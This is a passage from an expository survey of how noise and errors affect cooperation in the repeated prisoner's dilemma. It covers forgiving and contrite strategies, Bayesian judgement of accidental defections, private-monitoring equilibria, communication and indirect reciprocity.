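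Pairing a rule with a copy of itself also overstates how well rules perform when they depend on the partner's help. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) tested generous tit for tat, contrite tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift with implementation errors, in a mixed field based on the 63 entries to Axelrod's second tournament, which were not designed for noise. A program that Axelrod (1993) described in *Read Me (TourExec Documentation)* could run all 63 with an adjustable amount of noise. Wu and Axelrod also ran an ecological simulation, in which a rule's share of the population grows or shrinks with its score. Over time, rules that cope well with errors come to dominate such a population.

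Generous tit for tat was highly effective among players who had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit for tat did even better among players who had adapted, because it quickly restored cooperation without risking exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

Whether contrition restores cooperation depends on the partner's strategy. If a contrite player paired with an ordinary tit-for-tat player defects by mistake, it accepts one retaliation and cooperation resumes. If the tit-for-tat player defects by mistake, the contrite player retaliates with justification, the tit-for-tat player copies that defection, and the retaliation continues. Contrition repairs only the contrite player's own errors. Generosity can end a cycle of retaliation whoever started it, so it is more useful among partners who don't correct their own errors.

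### Does forgiveness undermine itself?

Critics of generosity worry about the occasional cheat, but also about unconditional cooperators slowly replacing generous players. In a population where everyone cooperates, the two do about equally well, so unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance. Each one that replaces a generous player makes defection more profitable. With the payoffs in the table, constant defectors earn more than generous players once unconditional cooperators make up about 19 percent of a population that otherwise uses generous tit for tat, and cooperation can then collapse.

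In Zagorsky and colleagues' study of players who move in turns, the most successful strategy was Forgiver, which retaliates once against a defection and then offers cooperation again, even if the partner has defected a second time. They found that opponents can exploit this forgiveness when cooperation is not valuable enough, and that Forgiver fails in a population that exploiters already dominate, however valuable cooperation is.

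Greater strictness does not solve the problem of drift, though. Errors reduce what tit-for-tat players earn with each other to 2.25, while an unconditional cooperator among them earns 2.81. Unconditional cooperators would therefore spread much faster among tit-for-tat players than among generous players, where the two payoffs are almost equal. Permanent punishment does not solve the problem either. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) concludes that when players are patient and mistakes are rare, only strategies whose punishments do not cause lasting losses can support full cooperation robustly.

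A better defence is to put unconditional cooperators at a disadvantage. Win-stay, lose-shift, the all-or-none rules, and the combination of tit for tat with its opposite do this by exploiting them. Contrite tit for tat has a milder effect. An unconditional cooperator never makes the justified retaliation that would compensate it for a partner's mistaken defection, so it scores 2.82 among contrite players, who score 2.90 with each other. Even if unconditional cooperators became more common for some other reason, defectors would gain an advantage only once unconditional cooperators made up about 48 percent of the population.

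In *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) study games in which each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other does. The game with cost c and benefit b is one of these. For strategies that respond only to the partner's last action, they prove that everyone can use the same one in equilibrium only if all the actions that occur pay equally well against it. Without errors, players who use generous tit for tat always cooperate with each other, so any forgiveness probability g up to 1 − c/b gives an equilibrium.

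Once implementation errors make both actions occur, cooperation and defection have to pay exactly the same. For generous tit for tat this leaves a single value,

g = 1 − c/[b(1 − 2ε)].

With b = 3c and ε = 0.05, the required g is 0.63, compared with an upper limit of 0.67 without errors. Generous players earn less than an unconditional cooperator if g is lower, and less than a constant defector if g is higher. Mutations and chance would keep pushing a real population off this exact value. In simulations of a three-action game, Lesigang and colleagues also found that equilibria in which players use only a few of the available actions arise more easily and last longer.

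The drift does not have to end in lasting defection. In an earlier version of the longer-memory paper, Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024) started simulated populations with only defectors, introduced random new strategies and let players imitate those who earned more. The strategies that best resisted replacement almost always kept cooperating after cooperation and forgave defections at rates within the calculated limits. Cooperation rose and fell with the share of such strategies. Longer memory increased cooperation when players could respond to the order of their partner's moves, but brought almost no improvement when they could only count defections.

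## Judging whether a defection was an accident

Generous tit for tat forgives a fixed share of defections, regardless of who the partner is or what they did before. A player who keeps a record can be more selective. If Ana defects once after cooperating for fifty rounds, she probably slipped, but if she had defected in half of those rounds, she probably meant it.

### Bayes' rule for a single defection

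Suppose Ben believes, before a round starts, that Ana will intend to cooperate with probability p. He then sees her defect. Either she meant to cooperate and slipped, which has probability εp, or she meant to defect and succeeded, which has probability (1 − ε)(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, the probability that she meant to cooperate is

εp / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)].

If ε = 0.05 and Ben was 90 percent sure beforehand that Ana was cooperative, the probability that her defection was an accident is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 32 percent. If he was 99 percent sure, it is 0.0495/(0.0495 + 0.0095), or 84 percent. His earlier confidence in her therefore changes whether the same defection looks deliberate or accidental.

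An accident is the likelier explanation when εp > (1 − ε)(1 − p), which simplifies to

p > 1 − ε.

At a 5 percent error rate, Ben therefore excuses the defection as an accident only if he was already more than 95 percent sure that Ana meant to cooperate. At a 1 percent error rate, he must have been more than 99 percent sure, because a defection is stronger evidence of bad intent when accidents are rare. Ben can use this condition to judge which explanation is more likely, but his best action also depends on the payoffs. If many rounds remain, he might reasonably cooperate even when the chance of an accident is only 32 percent, since he loses one point in that round if he is wrong but could lose two points per round for a long time in a needless feud.

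Ben can also use evidence from other rounds. If Ana's intention never changes, each defection he sees divides the odds in her favour by (1 − ε)/ε = 19, and each cooperation multiplies them by 19. If he starts 90 percent sure that she intends to cooperate, or at odds of 9 to 1, one defection followed by one cooperation returns him to 90 percent. If the cooperation comes first, the odds rise to 171 to 1, and he is still 90 percent sure after the defection. But real partners do change their intentions, and retaliation is an important reason.

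### A program that waits for more evidence

*Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a program that waits a few more rounds before judging whether a defection was an accident. It keeps four rules about its partner, one for each outcome of the previous round, and starts with the rules of tit for tat. If the partner responds to an outcome the same way several times in a row, the program records that response as a fixed rule. For outcomes with no fixed rule, it estimates the chance of cooperation from past rounds, giving recent ones more weight.

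When the partner breaks a fixed rule, the program keeps the rule and starts counting violations. The next response that fits the rule resets the count to zero. If the count passes a threshold, which was four in the best version, the program treats the partner as having changed and begins learning new rules.

The program picks the action with the highest expected total payoff over the next 60 rounds, assuming that the partner's rules will stay the same. If the partner seems to play tit for tat, the program always cooperates, whatever has just happened, so it needs no separate rule for forgiving. Suppose Ben runs the program and Ana, who plays tit for tat, defects by accident. Ben's model of her stays the same, so he cooperates in the next round, she copies his earlier cooperation, and no retaliation echo starts.

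A simple average would not work as well, because errors cluster. Au and Nau calculate that at a 10 percent error rate, a game of 200 rounds has an 84 percent chance of containing errors in two consecutive rounds and a 16 percent chance of containing errors in three. Such a cluster can make a program that relies on a recent average abandon a cooperative partner. They also entered a program that learned from averages and had a separate forgiveness rule. It placed around 30th in three runs of the competition and around 70th in the other two.

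The 2005 competition had 165 programs, a 10 percent rate of implementation errors, and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Programs did not find out when their own actions had gone wrong, so contrition was of little use. The best version of the program came third, with an average of 408.0 points per 200-round game. Tit for two tats came 30th with 388.4, and tit for tat came 33rd with 388.2. The top two programs each had 19 helpers that recognised them by their opening moves and then let them win. Including the helpers, those two teams averaged 379.9 and 351.7.

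Against the 105 programs outside such teams, the program reached mutual cooperation in 54 percent of rounds, compared with 55 percent for tit for two tats and 33 percent for tit for tat. But it cooperated with a defecting partner in only 15 percent of rounds, compared with 20 percent for both of the others. It was about as forgiving as tit for two tats and harder to exploit. These figures may slightly overstate its performance, because Au and Nau had entered nine versions, and most of them cooperated with each other. The method also works better with partners who have clear habits, because a partner who decides by chance follows few fixed rules that the program can use to detect an accident.

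### Inferring intentions from noisy actions

Mahadew and Shock build the Bayesian calculation into a learning agent. The agent treats both players' intentions as hidden and their actions as noisy evidence of them. It knows the error rate and learns the partner's strategy by counting how the partner's inferred intentions follow from earlier rounds. It chooses actions based on both their expected payoff and how much they would teach it about the partner. A comparison agent learns in the same way but assumes every action was intended.

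Because the agent plans several rounds ahead, the researchers ask how many defections it should blame on noise over a window of h rounds. They compare two explanations. In the first, the partner meant to cooperate throughout, which has prior probability pʰ, where p is now the learned chance that the partner still intends cooperation after a round in which both did. In the second, the partner meant to defect throughout, and this explanation gets the remaining probability, 1 − pʰ. The first explains k defections as k errors, and the second explains the h − k cooperative actions as errors. The first is likelier for up to

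k* = ⌊½(h + ln[pʰ/(1 − pʰ)] / ln[(1 − ε)/ε])⌋

defections, where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. With ε = 0.05, p = 0.954 and h = 5, the expression inside the brackets is about 2.7, so the agent excuses two defections in five rounds. With h = 1 the formula gives back the condition p > 1 − ε.

The formula leads agents to excuse slightly too many defections because it leaves out partners who meant only some of their defections. Suppose a partner intends to cooperate in each round with probability 0.954, independently of the other rounds. If an agent sees two defections in five rounds, the chance that both were accidents is only about 27 percent, so by this calculation the agent should excuse one defection rather than two.

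In the main experiments, each pairing played 5,000 rounds with each of 30 random seeds, at error rates from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 points. Mahadew and Shock report that the agent that infers intentions consistently did better than the comparison agent against tit for tat, although their scores converged at 25 percent. The advantage was small. In shorter runs that the researchers used to choose settings, the inferring agent earned 2.78 points per round at a 5 percent error rate, and the comparison agent earned 2.77. An unconditional cooperator would earn 2.81 under the same conditions, so inferring intentions could add little against a partner it is best to forgive every time.

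The advantage also depended on the agents' incentive to seek information. Without it, neither agent reached 20 percent mutual cooperation with tit for tat at any error rate above zero. Against win-stay, lose-shift, which both agents learned to exploit, the inferring agent scored slightly lower because its trust in the partner delayed the exploitation.

### Why two such agents can fail together

Two inferring agents cooperated well at low error rates, but their cooperation collapsed as the error rate rose from 10 to 15 percent. The table gives the share of rounds in which both cooperated. The second column is the agent's estimate, after 500 rounds of learning, of the probability that a cooperative partner will keep intending to cooperate for five rounds. The last column is the share that two unconditional cooperators would reach.

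| Error rate | Estimated chance of five cooperative intentions | Mutual cooperation, neutral start | Mutual cooperation, start favouring reciprocity | Most that errors allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| 10% | 61% | 60% | 80% | 81% |
| 15% | 26% | 25% | 71% | 72% |

In the long run, two tit-for-tat players would both cooperate in 25 percent of rounds, the same rate as two players who chose by coin toss. The comparison agent's cooperation instead declined gradually.

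The agents failed because of a change in how often their partners meant to defect, not because they confused accidents with hostility. Even with a 15 percent error rate, a partner who meant to cooperate for five rounds would stay within the two excusable defections 97 percent of the time. A partner who meant to defect in all five would stay within that limit less than 3 percent of the time.

The spiral starts when one or more errors push Ben's belief in Ana below one half, so he defects on purpose. Ana correctly infers that he meant it and retaliates on purpose, and Ben correctly infers that she meant it too. Both add the episode to their counts, which lowers p and makes the next accident harder to excuse. At error rates of 5 and 10 percent, p exceeded 1 − ε only after rounds in which both had meant to cooperate. At 15 percent, it stayed at or below that threshold even after those rounds.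 Judging one action at a time would therefore not have restored cooperation. Tit for tat cannot become part of such a spiral because it has no beliefs to revise.

However, the collapse isn't inevitable. The fourth column shows agents that began by assuming that partners reciprocate. At 15 percent errors they cooperated almost as often as the errors allowed, whereas agents that began by expecting defection cooperated only 14 percent of the time. Slower learning also helped. In the shorter runs at 5 percent errors, agents that planned five rounds ahead cooperated with each other in 16 percent of rounds when they revised their model every 5 rounds, and in 82 percent when they revised it every 50.

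These agents also do not model what their partner believes about them. Ben infers that Ana meant to defect, but he does not consider whether she did so because she thought he had turned hostile. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) simulated agents that do model their partner's beliefs. Each agent values its partner's payoff in proportion to its belief that the partner is the same kind of agent. It also infers what the partner believes from what both have seen. If Alice withholds help after Bob withheld his, Bob can explain this as reciprocity instead of selfishness.

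In evolutionary simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, cooperation based on fixed rules broke down once the error rate exceeded 10 percent, while agents that inferred their partner's type remained the most successful at two to three times that rate. These agents forgive more as trust grows, so they excuse an error late in a good relationship more readily than one at the start. They are only loosely comparable to Mahadew and Shock's agents, because they started with a list of possible partner types and a 50 percent belief that the partner was like them. Their shortcut for inferring each other's beliefs also requires that both saw the same events. When agents instead judged each other by watching interactions with third parties, selfish players took over once observers misperceived 7.5 percent of actions, although cooperation could survive implementation errors above 20 percent.

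### Defections disguised as accidents

A player who excuses accidents gives the partner a reason to fake them. Au and Nau describe a "hypocrite" that usually plays like tit for tat but occasionally defects against a cooperator. Their program cannot distinguish these defections from noise, because each one ends before the count reaches the threshold.

The Bayesian condition has the same weakness. Since 1 − p is the probability that Ana means to defect, p > 1 − ε holds whenever she defects on purpose less often than errors occur. Even if Ben knows her exact rate, he will judge each defection more likely an accident than not. At ε = 0.05, Ana could plan to defect in just under 5 percent of rounds and gain almost 0.09 points per round, while Ben would lose about 0.14. The higher the error rate, the more often she can defect on purpose without Ben judging any one defection to be probably deliberate.

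Over enough rounds, Ana's total shows that some of her defections are deliberate. If she defects deliberately in 5 percent of rounds, she defects in 9.5 percent altogether, once accidents are included. Over 20 rounds, that is about two defections instead of the one expected from accidents alone, which proves nothing. Over 1,000 rounds, it is about 95 instead of 50, far more than chance would explain.

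Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses That May Have Been Committed*, turned this into a policy. The economist considered an authority, such as a tax office, that can see an offence but not whether the person meant it. In a single encounter, leniency invites deliberate offences. In an endless series, the authority can punish an offence only if the person's past rate of offending exceeds the accident rate α by more than a margin

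√[2kα(1 − α) ln(ln t)/t],

where t is the number of rounds so far and k is any number above 1. The margin shrinks slowly enough that an honest person is almost certain to face punishment only a finite number of times. It still shrinks to zero, so nobody can raise their long-run average payoff by offending deliberately.

With α = 0.05 and k = 1.1, the authority tolerates an offence rate of about 9 percent after 100 rounds, 6.4 percent after 1,000 and 5.5 percent after 10,000. A fixed margin would not work, because a person could keep committing some deliberate offences forever without exceeding it. With no margin, the authority would keep punishing honest people.

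Rubinstein's result depends on a very long horizon and on players who care only about their long-run average. In a ten-round game the margin would be about 9 percentage points, wide enough for one deliberate defection to go unpunished. The result also relies on an authority whose punishments can't be mistaken for offences. In the prisoner's dilemma, players can punish only by defecting, so a player who enforces such a policy adds defections to their own record.

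Players could instead say when they have defected by accident, but a player who defected on purpose can say the same thing. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (2017), Arechar, Dreber and colleagues let participants in a noisy repeated game announce their intended action. Most messages were honest, but most participants lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when the payoffs strongly favoured it and reduced it when they did not, so a claim of accident is least useful when players are most tempted to lie.

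## When the players saw different things

After a perception error, the two players remember the same round differently. How much trouble this causes depends on whether they at least share the faulty information.

Firms in a cartel often cannot see each other's output, but they all see the market price. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter described a cartel in which random changes in demand also move the price. If the price falls below a trigger level, every firm raises its output for a fixed number of periods, then cuts back again. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every firm knows that the low price came from weak demand. They still raise output, because otherwise any firm could overproduce and blame demand. Since they all see the same price, they start and end the price war together.

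Such a signal is public but unreliable, and it may not show who cheated. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two firms in which the price is high 90 percent of the time if both restrict output and 80 percent if only one does. A low price therefore has to leave both firms worse off, so they lose some of the gains from cooperation however patient they are.

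Under private monitoring, each player gets its own imperfect signal and does not know the other's. The economist George Stigler's example was secret price cutting, where a firm sees only its own sales and cannot tell whether they fell because a rival cut its price or because demand was weak. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, argues that these games are difficult because the players lack common information. Ana cannot work out whether Ben is about to punish her, because that depends on signals she never saw.

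### Why grim trigger fails

Suppose Ana and Ben both play grim trigger, and each independently misreads the other's move with probability ε = 0.05. In round 1 Ana sees a defection. Grim trigger opens with cooperation, so if she is sure of Ben's strategy, she knows she misread him. There is also a 95 percent chance that Ben read her correctly and still means to cooperate.

If Ana punishes him, she will probably start the conflict herself. With a continuation probability of 0.9 and the usual payoffs, she expects about 14.0 points from round 2 on if she starts defecting, and about 20.7 if she ignores the signal and follows grim trigger from then on. So she ignores it, and Ben would do the same in her place. But then either player could defect in round 1 to earn 5 points instead of 3, and the other would dismiss the signal as an error, so the plan to cooperate fails.

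Jehiel and Samuelson (2023) point out in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* that more precise monitoring does not help. At a 1 percent error rate, Ana would be 99 percent sure that Ben saw nothing wrong, so she would have even less reason to punish.

The economist Hitoshi Matsushima generalised this reasoning in 1991. As Jehiel and Samuelson state his result, three assumptions together rule out cooperation: errors are independent, players do not randomise, and a player acts the same way whenever it holds the same beliefs about what the other has seen. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is then defection in every round. Each way to restore cooperation drops at least one of these assumptions or lets the players talk.

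Errors may not be independent, for example. If a server failure tends to garble both players' messages at once, Ana can take a bad signal as evidence that Ben has seen one too, so punishing makes sense again. Bhaskar and Obara (2000), in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, show that grim trigger can be an equilibrium without randomisation if errors coincide often enough. But Mailath and Morris (2002), in *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, found that grim trigger often fails even when signals are so strongly correlated that they are arbitrarily close to public. Strategies that depend only on a limited number of past rounds are safer, because an old disagreement eventually falls outside the rounds both players consider.

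### Random play that keeps bad signals informative

Ana ignores a bad signal because she is certain that Ben cooperated. Sekiguchi (1997), in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*, removed that certainty and obtained the first nearly efficient equilibrium for this kind of game. Before round 1, each player secretly chooses grim trigger with probability π and constant defection with probability 1 − π, so a bad signal may be evidence that the other player chose constant defection.

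Let μ be Ana's belief that Ben is still cooperating under grim trigger. Bhaskar and Obara write her gain from playing grim trigger instead of constant defection as

μ(V_CC − V_DC) − (1 − μ)(V_DD − V_CD).

V_DC is the expected total of a constant defector (D) against a grim-trigger player (C), and the other terms follow the same pattern. The players are willing to randomise only if this gain is zero at μ = π. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.6, V_CC = 7.05, V_DC = 6.62, V_DD = 2.50 and V_CD = 1.47, which gives π = 0.705.

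The same number is the threshold for later rounds: Ana should cooperate if μ is above 0.705 and defect if it is below. After she cooperates and sees Ben cooperate, Bayes' rule changes her belief to

μ(1 − ε)² / [μ(1 − ε) + (1 − μ)ε],

and after she cooperates and sees a defection, to

με(1 − ε) / [με + (1 − μ)(1 − ε)].

The extra factor of 1 − ε in each numerator is the chance that Ben also read her correctly. A good first signal raises her belief from 70.5 percent to 93 percent, and a bad one lowers it to 11 percent. Ana therefore wants to do what grim trigger prescribes.

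A bad signal after many good ones is harder to interpret. Sekiguchi (2000), in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, observes that it has two equally likely explanations, each requiring one error. Either Ana has just misread Ben, or Ben misread her a round earlier and is now punishing her. Her belief that Ben is still cooperating therefore falls to about one half (at most 46 percent in this example), and she defects only if the threshold is higher than that.

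This is why the construction needs players who are not too patient. At δ = 0.9 the threshold would be only 13 percent, and Ana would keep cooperating after such a signal. Patient players can avoid this problem by dividing the game into several. If they divide it into five, with rounds 1, 6, 11 and so on as the first game and rounds 2, 7, 12 and so on as the second, the chance of reaching the next round of any one game is 0.9⁵ = 0.59.

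Players who use this mixture lose a good deal of cooperation. In the example with δ = 0.6, each player averages 2.16 points per round, because either may start as a defector and a single misreading normally ends cooperation. The average approaches 3 only as errors disappear and δ comes close to 1/2, the lowest value at which grim trigger works without errors. Obara (1999) extended the same mixture to groups of any size.

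### Making beliefs irrelevant

With other strategies, Ana doesn't need to guess what Ben saw. The economist Michele Piccione constructed such strategies in 1998, as did Ely and Välimäki (1999) in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each player randomises so that the other is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, call an equilibrium belief-free if each player's plan remains optimal whatever the other player has seen. In such an equilibrium, Ana would have no reason to change her plan even if she secretly read Ben's notes on the game.

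The condition is easy to write out for a memory-one strategy. Let p(CD) be Ben's probability of cooperating after he cooperated and saw Ana defect, whether or not she really did. Let Δ be how much more Ana expects in total when Ben is about to cooperate than when he is about to defect. She is indifferent in both cases if

T − R = δ(1 − 2ε)[p(CC) − p(CD)]Δ

P − S = δ(1 − 2ε)[p(DC) − p(DD)]Δ.

The left side is what she gains now by defecting. The right side is what she can expect to lose. Her defection raises the chance that Ben sees a defection by 1 − 2ε, which makes him less likely to cooperate, and each lost chance of cooperation costs her Δ if there is another round. The value of Δ itself follows from

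Δ = R − S + δΔ{(1 − ε)[p(CC) − p(DC)] + ε[p(CD) − p(DD)]}.

In one solution with δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, Ben cooperates whenever he saw Ana cooperate. After seeing her defect, he cooperates with probability 0.16 if he had cooperated himself and 0.58 if he had defected. He is stricter when he had cooperated because defecting gains Ana 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

If the two gains are equal, as in a game where cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, one degree of generosity is enough. The strategy is then generous tit for tat with

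g = 1 − c/[δb(1 − 2ε)].

For very long games this is the same single value that Lesigang and colleagues found for implementation errors.

If Ben also starts by cooperating, Ana's average payoff per round is

R − ε(T − R)/(1 − 2ε),

or 2.89 at a 5 percent error rate. The same figure applies at δ = 0.6, where Sekiguchi's mixture earns 2.16. Ely and Välimäki proved much more than this. If players are patient and monitoring is accurate enough, such strategies can support any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it could guarantee itself. But the prisoner's dilemma is a favourable case, and Ely and colleagues found that belief-free strategies support a smaller set of payoffs in most other games.

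### Why would an indifferent player cooperate?

Ben's strategy works only if he uses exactly the right probabilities, and he has no incentive to do so. Ana's strategy makes all his actions equally good, so he loses nothing by ignoring his signals. *(Ab)using Indifference* (2026) proposes the principle that players do not act on private information that leaves their preferences unchanged. Ben's signal about Ana is this kind of information, and if he ignored it, she could defect freely.

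In *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008) gave each player a small random payoff bonus that the other could not see, so that players would rarely be exactly indifferent. They found that Ely and Välimäki's strategies with one round of memory were not the limit of any equilibria with one round of memory in the changed game. The probabilities these strategies require also depend on δ. Cavounidis and colleagues looked for equilibria that remain optimal for every sufficiently high δ at once. In the prisoner's dilemma with independent private errors, only constant defection meets this condition.

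Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, considers what happens when a few people in a population switch to another strategy. In the example above, a constant defector earns 2.89 per round against Ben, just as Ana does. Two constant defectors earn 1 each, but Ben earns only 0.53 against one. Defectors therefore do better once they can meet each other, and the population has no tendency to return to the equilibrium. Heller proves that in the prisoner's dilemma every belief-free equilibrium with any cooperation is unstable in this way, and that Bhaskar and Obara's equilibria are unstable too.

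The formulas for this solution also imply that players should retaliate more mildly when signals are more accurate, because each signal carries more weight. But Heller cites an experiment in which people retaliated more harshly when monitoring improved.

Jehiel and Samuelson do not assume that players understand each other's strategies exactly. Their players consult a record of earlier games that lists actions but not private signals, and sort the histories into those with a defection and those without. In a small example, people cooperated in 5 of 8 choices when nobody had defected before and in 1 of 4 choices afterwards. Ana would conclude that a defection makes a partner much less likely to cooperate, even when the partner could not have noticed it. This mistaken belief gives her an incentive to cooperate that she would not have if she understood her partner's strategy correctly.

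### Judging in blocks of rounds

When monitoring is poor, one signal is weak evidence, but many together can be strong. Suppose Ben misreads 30 percent of Ana's actions. Over a block of 100 rounds, he expects to see about 30 defections if she always cooperates and 70 if she always defects. If he concludes that she is defecting only when he sees more than 50, he will misjudge her in fewer than one in ten thousand blocks, whichever she does.

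In strategies of this kind, a player reviews the partner's record at the end of each block instead of reacting to every signal. As with Rubinstein's conviction policy, the limit must not be so lax that Ana can get away with deliberate defections. She must also not find out too early how her review is going, because if she knew she had already failed, she would have no reason to cooperate for the rest of the block. According to Jehiel and Samuelson, earlier versions avoided this problem by assuming that errors were independent, so that Ana's own signals gave her no clue about Ben's.

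Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, also uses reviews, but allows errors to be correlated. The theorem covers two-player games in general. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than they could secure alone, without talking to each other or watching a shared random device. The result holds for all but exceptional signal structures. Monitoring need not be nearly perfect, but there must be enough different possible signals, so a report of only "cooperated" or "defected" may be too coarse.

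This result, like the folk theorems for games without errors, guarantees only that a cooperative equilibrium exists, not that two players will find it. There is also a limit to how much noise patience can make up for. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derive a limit on the strength of incentives that depends jointly on patience, the precision of monitoring and the variation in payoffs.

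### Exchanging reports

Players who can talk could tell each other what they saw. That would make their private signals public, and they could then start and end punishments together, as Green and Porter's firms do. But players may not report honestly. If Ben's report that Ana defected leads to a conflict that hurts him too, he would rather say that she cooperated.

Two papers from 1998, one by Olivier Compte and the other by Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, solve this by making each player indifferent between an honest report and a false one. Ben's report affects how well Ana does later, but not how well he does himself. In Heller's account, players publicly report their signals, sometimes with a delay, and have strict incentives when they choose their actions. Only the reports depend on indifference, which makes the equilibria more stable than belief-free ones. Heller leaves open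 whether any equilibrium without communication can sustain cooperation stably when errors are independent. If none can, competition authorities would have good reason to look for messages between firms.

Sugaya's *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2012) shows that patient players who can send free public messages can sustain any payoffs that are better for everyone than an equilibrium of the one-round game, as long as different actions leave statistically different traces. All of these results assume that the messages arrive intact.

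In larger groups, reports may have to pass through other people. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players who see and talk to only their neighbours in a network. A folk theorem holds for all payoffs in such games exactly when the network stays connected after the removal of any one player. If Ana can reach Carl only through Ben, Ben can suppress or falsify her report, but a second route would let her report reach Carl without him.

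Reassurance can help even without a full exchange of records. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models two groups whose members meet in turn, each with one unreliable memory of a past encounter. Those who remember hostility can give up some of their payoff to send a private message of peace. Being able to send these messages makes new conflicts less likely but does not shorten a conflict that has already begun. If messages sometimes leak, peace can become entrenched after a publicly known success, or distrust after a publicly known failure.

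### The feud between two contrite players

Contrite tit for tat, which makes the player at fault accept one retaliation, works well only if both players agree on who was at fault. Suppose Ana and Ben both use it, and the only error is that Ben mistakes Ana's cooperation for a defection in round 2.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Ana's conclusion | Ben's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | C | Both are in good standing | Ana defected without cause |
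| 3 | C | D | Ben defected without cause | Ana has made amends |
| 4 | D | C | Ben has made amends | Ana defected without cause |
| 5 | C | D | Ben defected without cause | Ana has made amends |

From round 3 on, the players take turns defecting. Each regards its own defections as justified and the other's as new offences, so neither feels any contrition.

If all errors are perception errors, the rule is identical to tit for tat. A contrite player defects on purpose only when it thinks it has cause, so it always considers itself in good standing. It therefore treats every defection it sees as unjustified and retaliates. One misreading then sets off the same lasting series of retaliations as a slip between two tit-for-tat players. Maarten Boerlijst, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund pointed out this weakness in *The Logic of Contrition* (1997).

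The table compares long-run cooperation between two users of each rule at ε = 0.05.

| Rule | Implementation errors | Perception errors |
|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit for tat | 90.9% | 50% |
| Generous tit for tat, g = 1/3 | 87.5% | 91.7% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Tit for tat | 50% | 50% |

Generous tit for tat does slightly better with perception errors because Ben sometimes forgives a defection that never happened, and the error then has no effect. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a misreading leads to one round in which only Ben defects, then one in which both defect, after which both cooperate again. Both rules work without determining who started the conflict. Boerlijst and colleagues also proposed Prudent Pavlov, a more cautious variant of win-stay, lose-shift that handles both kinds of error.

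### When opinions about third parties drift apart

In a group, people also judge those they have only watched. Someone who helps others earns a good reputation and receives help in turn, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. Many rules for assigning reputations don't count justified refusals against a person. Under one such rule, stern judging, it is good to help a good person or refuse a bad one, and bad to do the opposite.

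Suppose Ben misreads one of Carl's actions and decides that Carl is bad, while Ana thinks Carl is good. Dora then helps Carl. Ana concludes that Dora is good, but Ben concludes that she is bad because she helped someone he thinks is bad. When Ana helps Dora, Ben thinks worse of Ana. Ben's one error has lowered his opinion of three people, although he saw the last two actions correctly.

The drift follows the same arithmetic as tit for tat. Let q be the chance that two observers agree about the person who might receive help. They see the helper's action the same way with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Under stern judging they agree about the helper if they agree on both the recipient and the action, or on neither. The chance of agreement after this judgement is therefore

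q′ = [(1 − ε)² + ε²]q + 2ε(1 − ε)(1 − q).

This moves q toward one half, and each further judgement multiplies the distance from one half by (1 − 2ε)². At a 5 percent error rate, that distance halves after about three judgements in a chain. Eventually, two observers agree about a third person only half the time, as they would by chance.

Some rules fail less completely. If observers call everyone who helps good and everyone who refuses bad, their disagreements don't spread, but people lose reputation for refusing to help a known cheat. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Christian Hilbe, Laura Schmid and colleagues tested the "leading eight", a family of rules that includes stern judging and sustains cooperation when everyone shares opinions. They found that most of the eight were no longer stable once opinions were private and observers made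 perception errors. Even when one of the rules did spread, cooperation could fall considerably.

Later work offers several remedies. *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (2019), by Arunas Radzvilavicius, Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, lets observers judge an action from the actor's point of view. Ben would then approve of Dora's help because she thought Carl was good, even though he disagreed with her about Carl. If observers always knew the actor's opinion, two of them would disagree about Dora only when exactly one had misread her action, which happens 9.5 percent of the time at ε = 0.05. In practice, they would have to guess her opinion.

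A group can also replace private opinions with a common one. In *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (2021), Radzvilavicius, Taylor Kessinger and Plotkin study institutions that observe people and broadcast a shared verdict. This restores agreement, but everyone then relies on the institution's accuracy and honesty.

*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023), by Schmid, Farbod Ekbatani and colleagues, keeps opinions private but replaces the labels "good" and "bad" with a numerical score. People cooperate with anyone whose score is above a threshold, so one misread action usually lowers a good reputation without destroying it. Four of the leading eight rules remained robust to private, unreliable information when observers used scores.

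## How people play when actions can go wrong

People in a noisy game have to find their own rule, and they usually decide within a couple of seconds. Fudenberg and colleagues ran an experiment at Harvard University to find out what people do, and later researchers have used its results for comparison.

### The Harvard experiment

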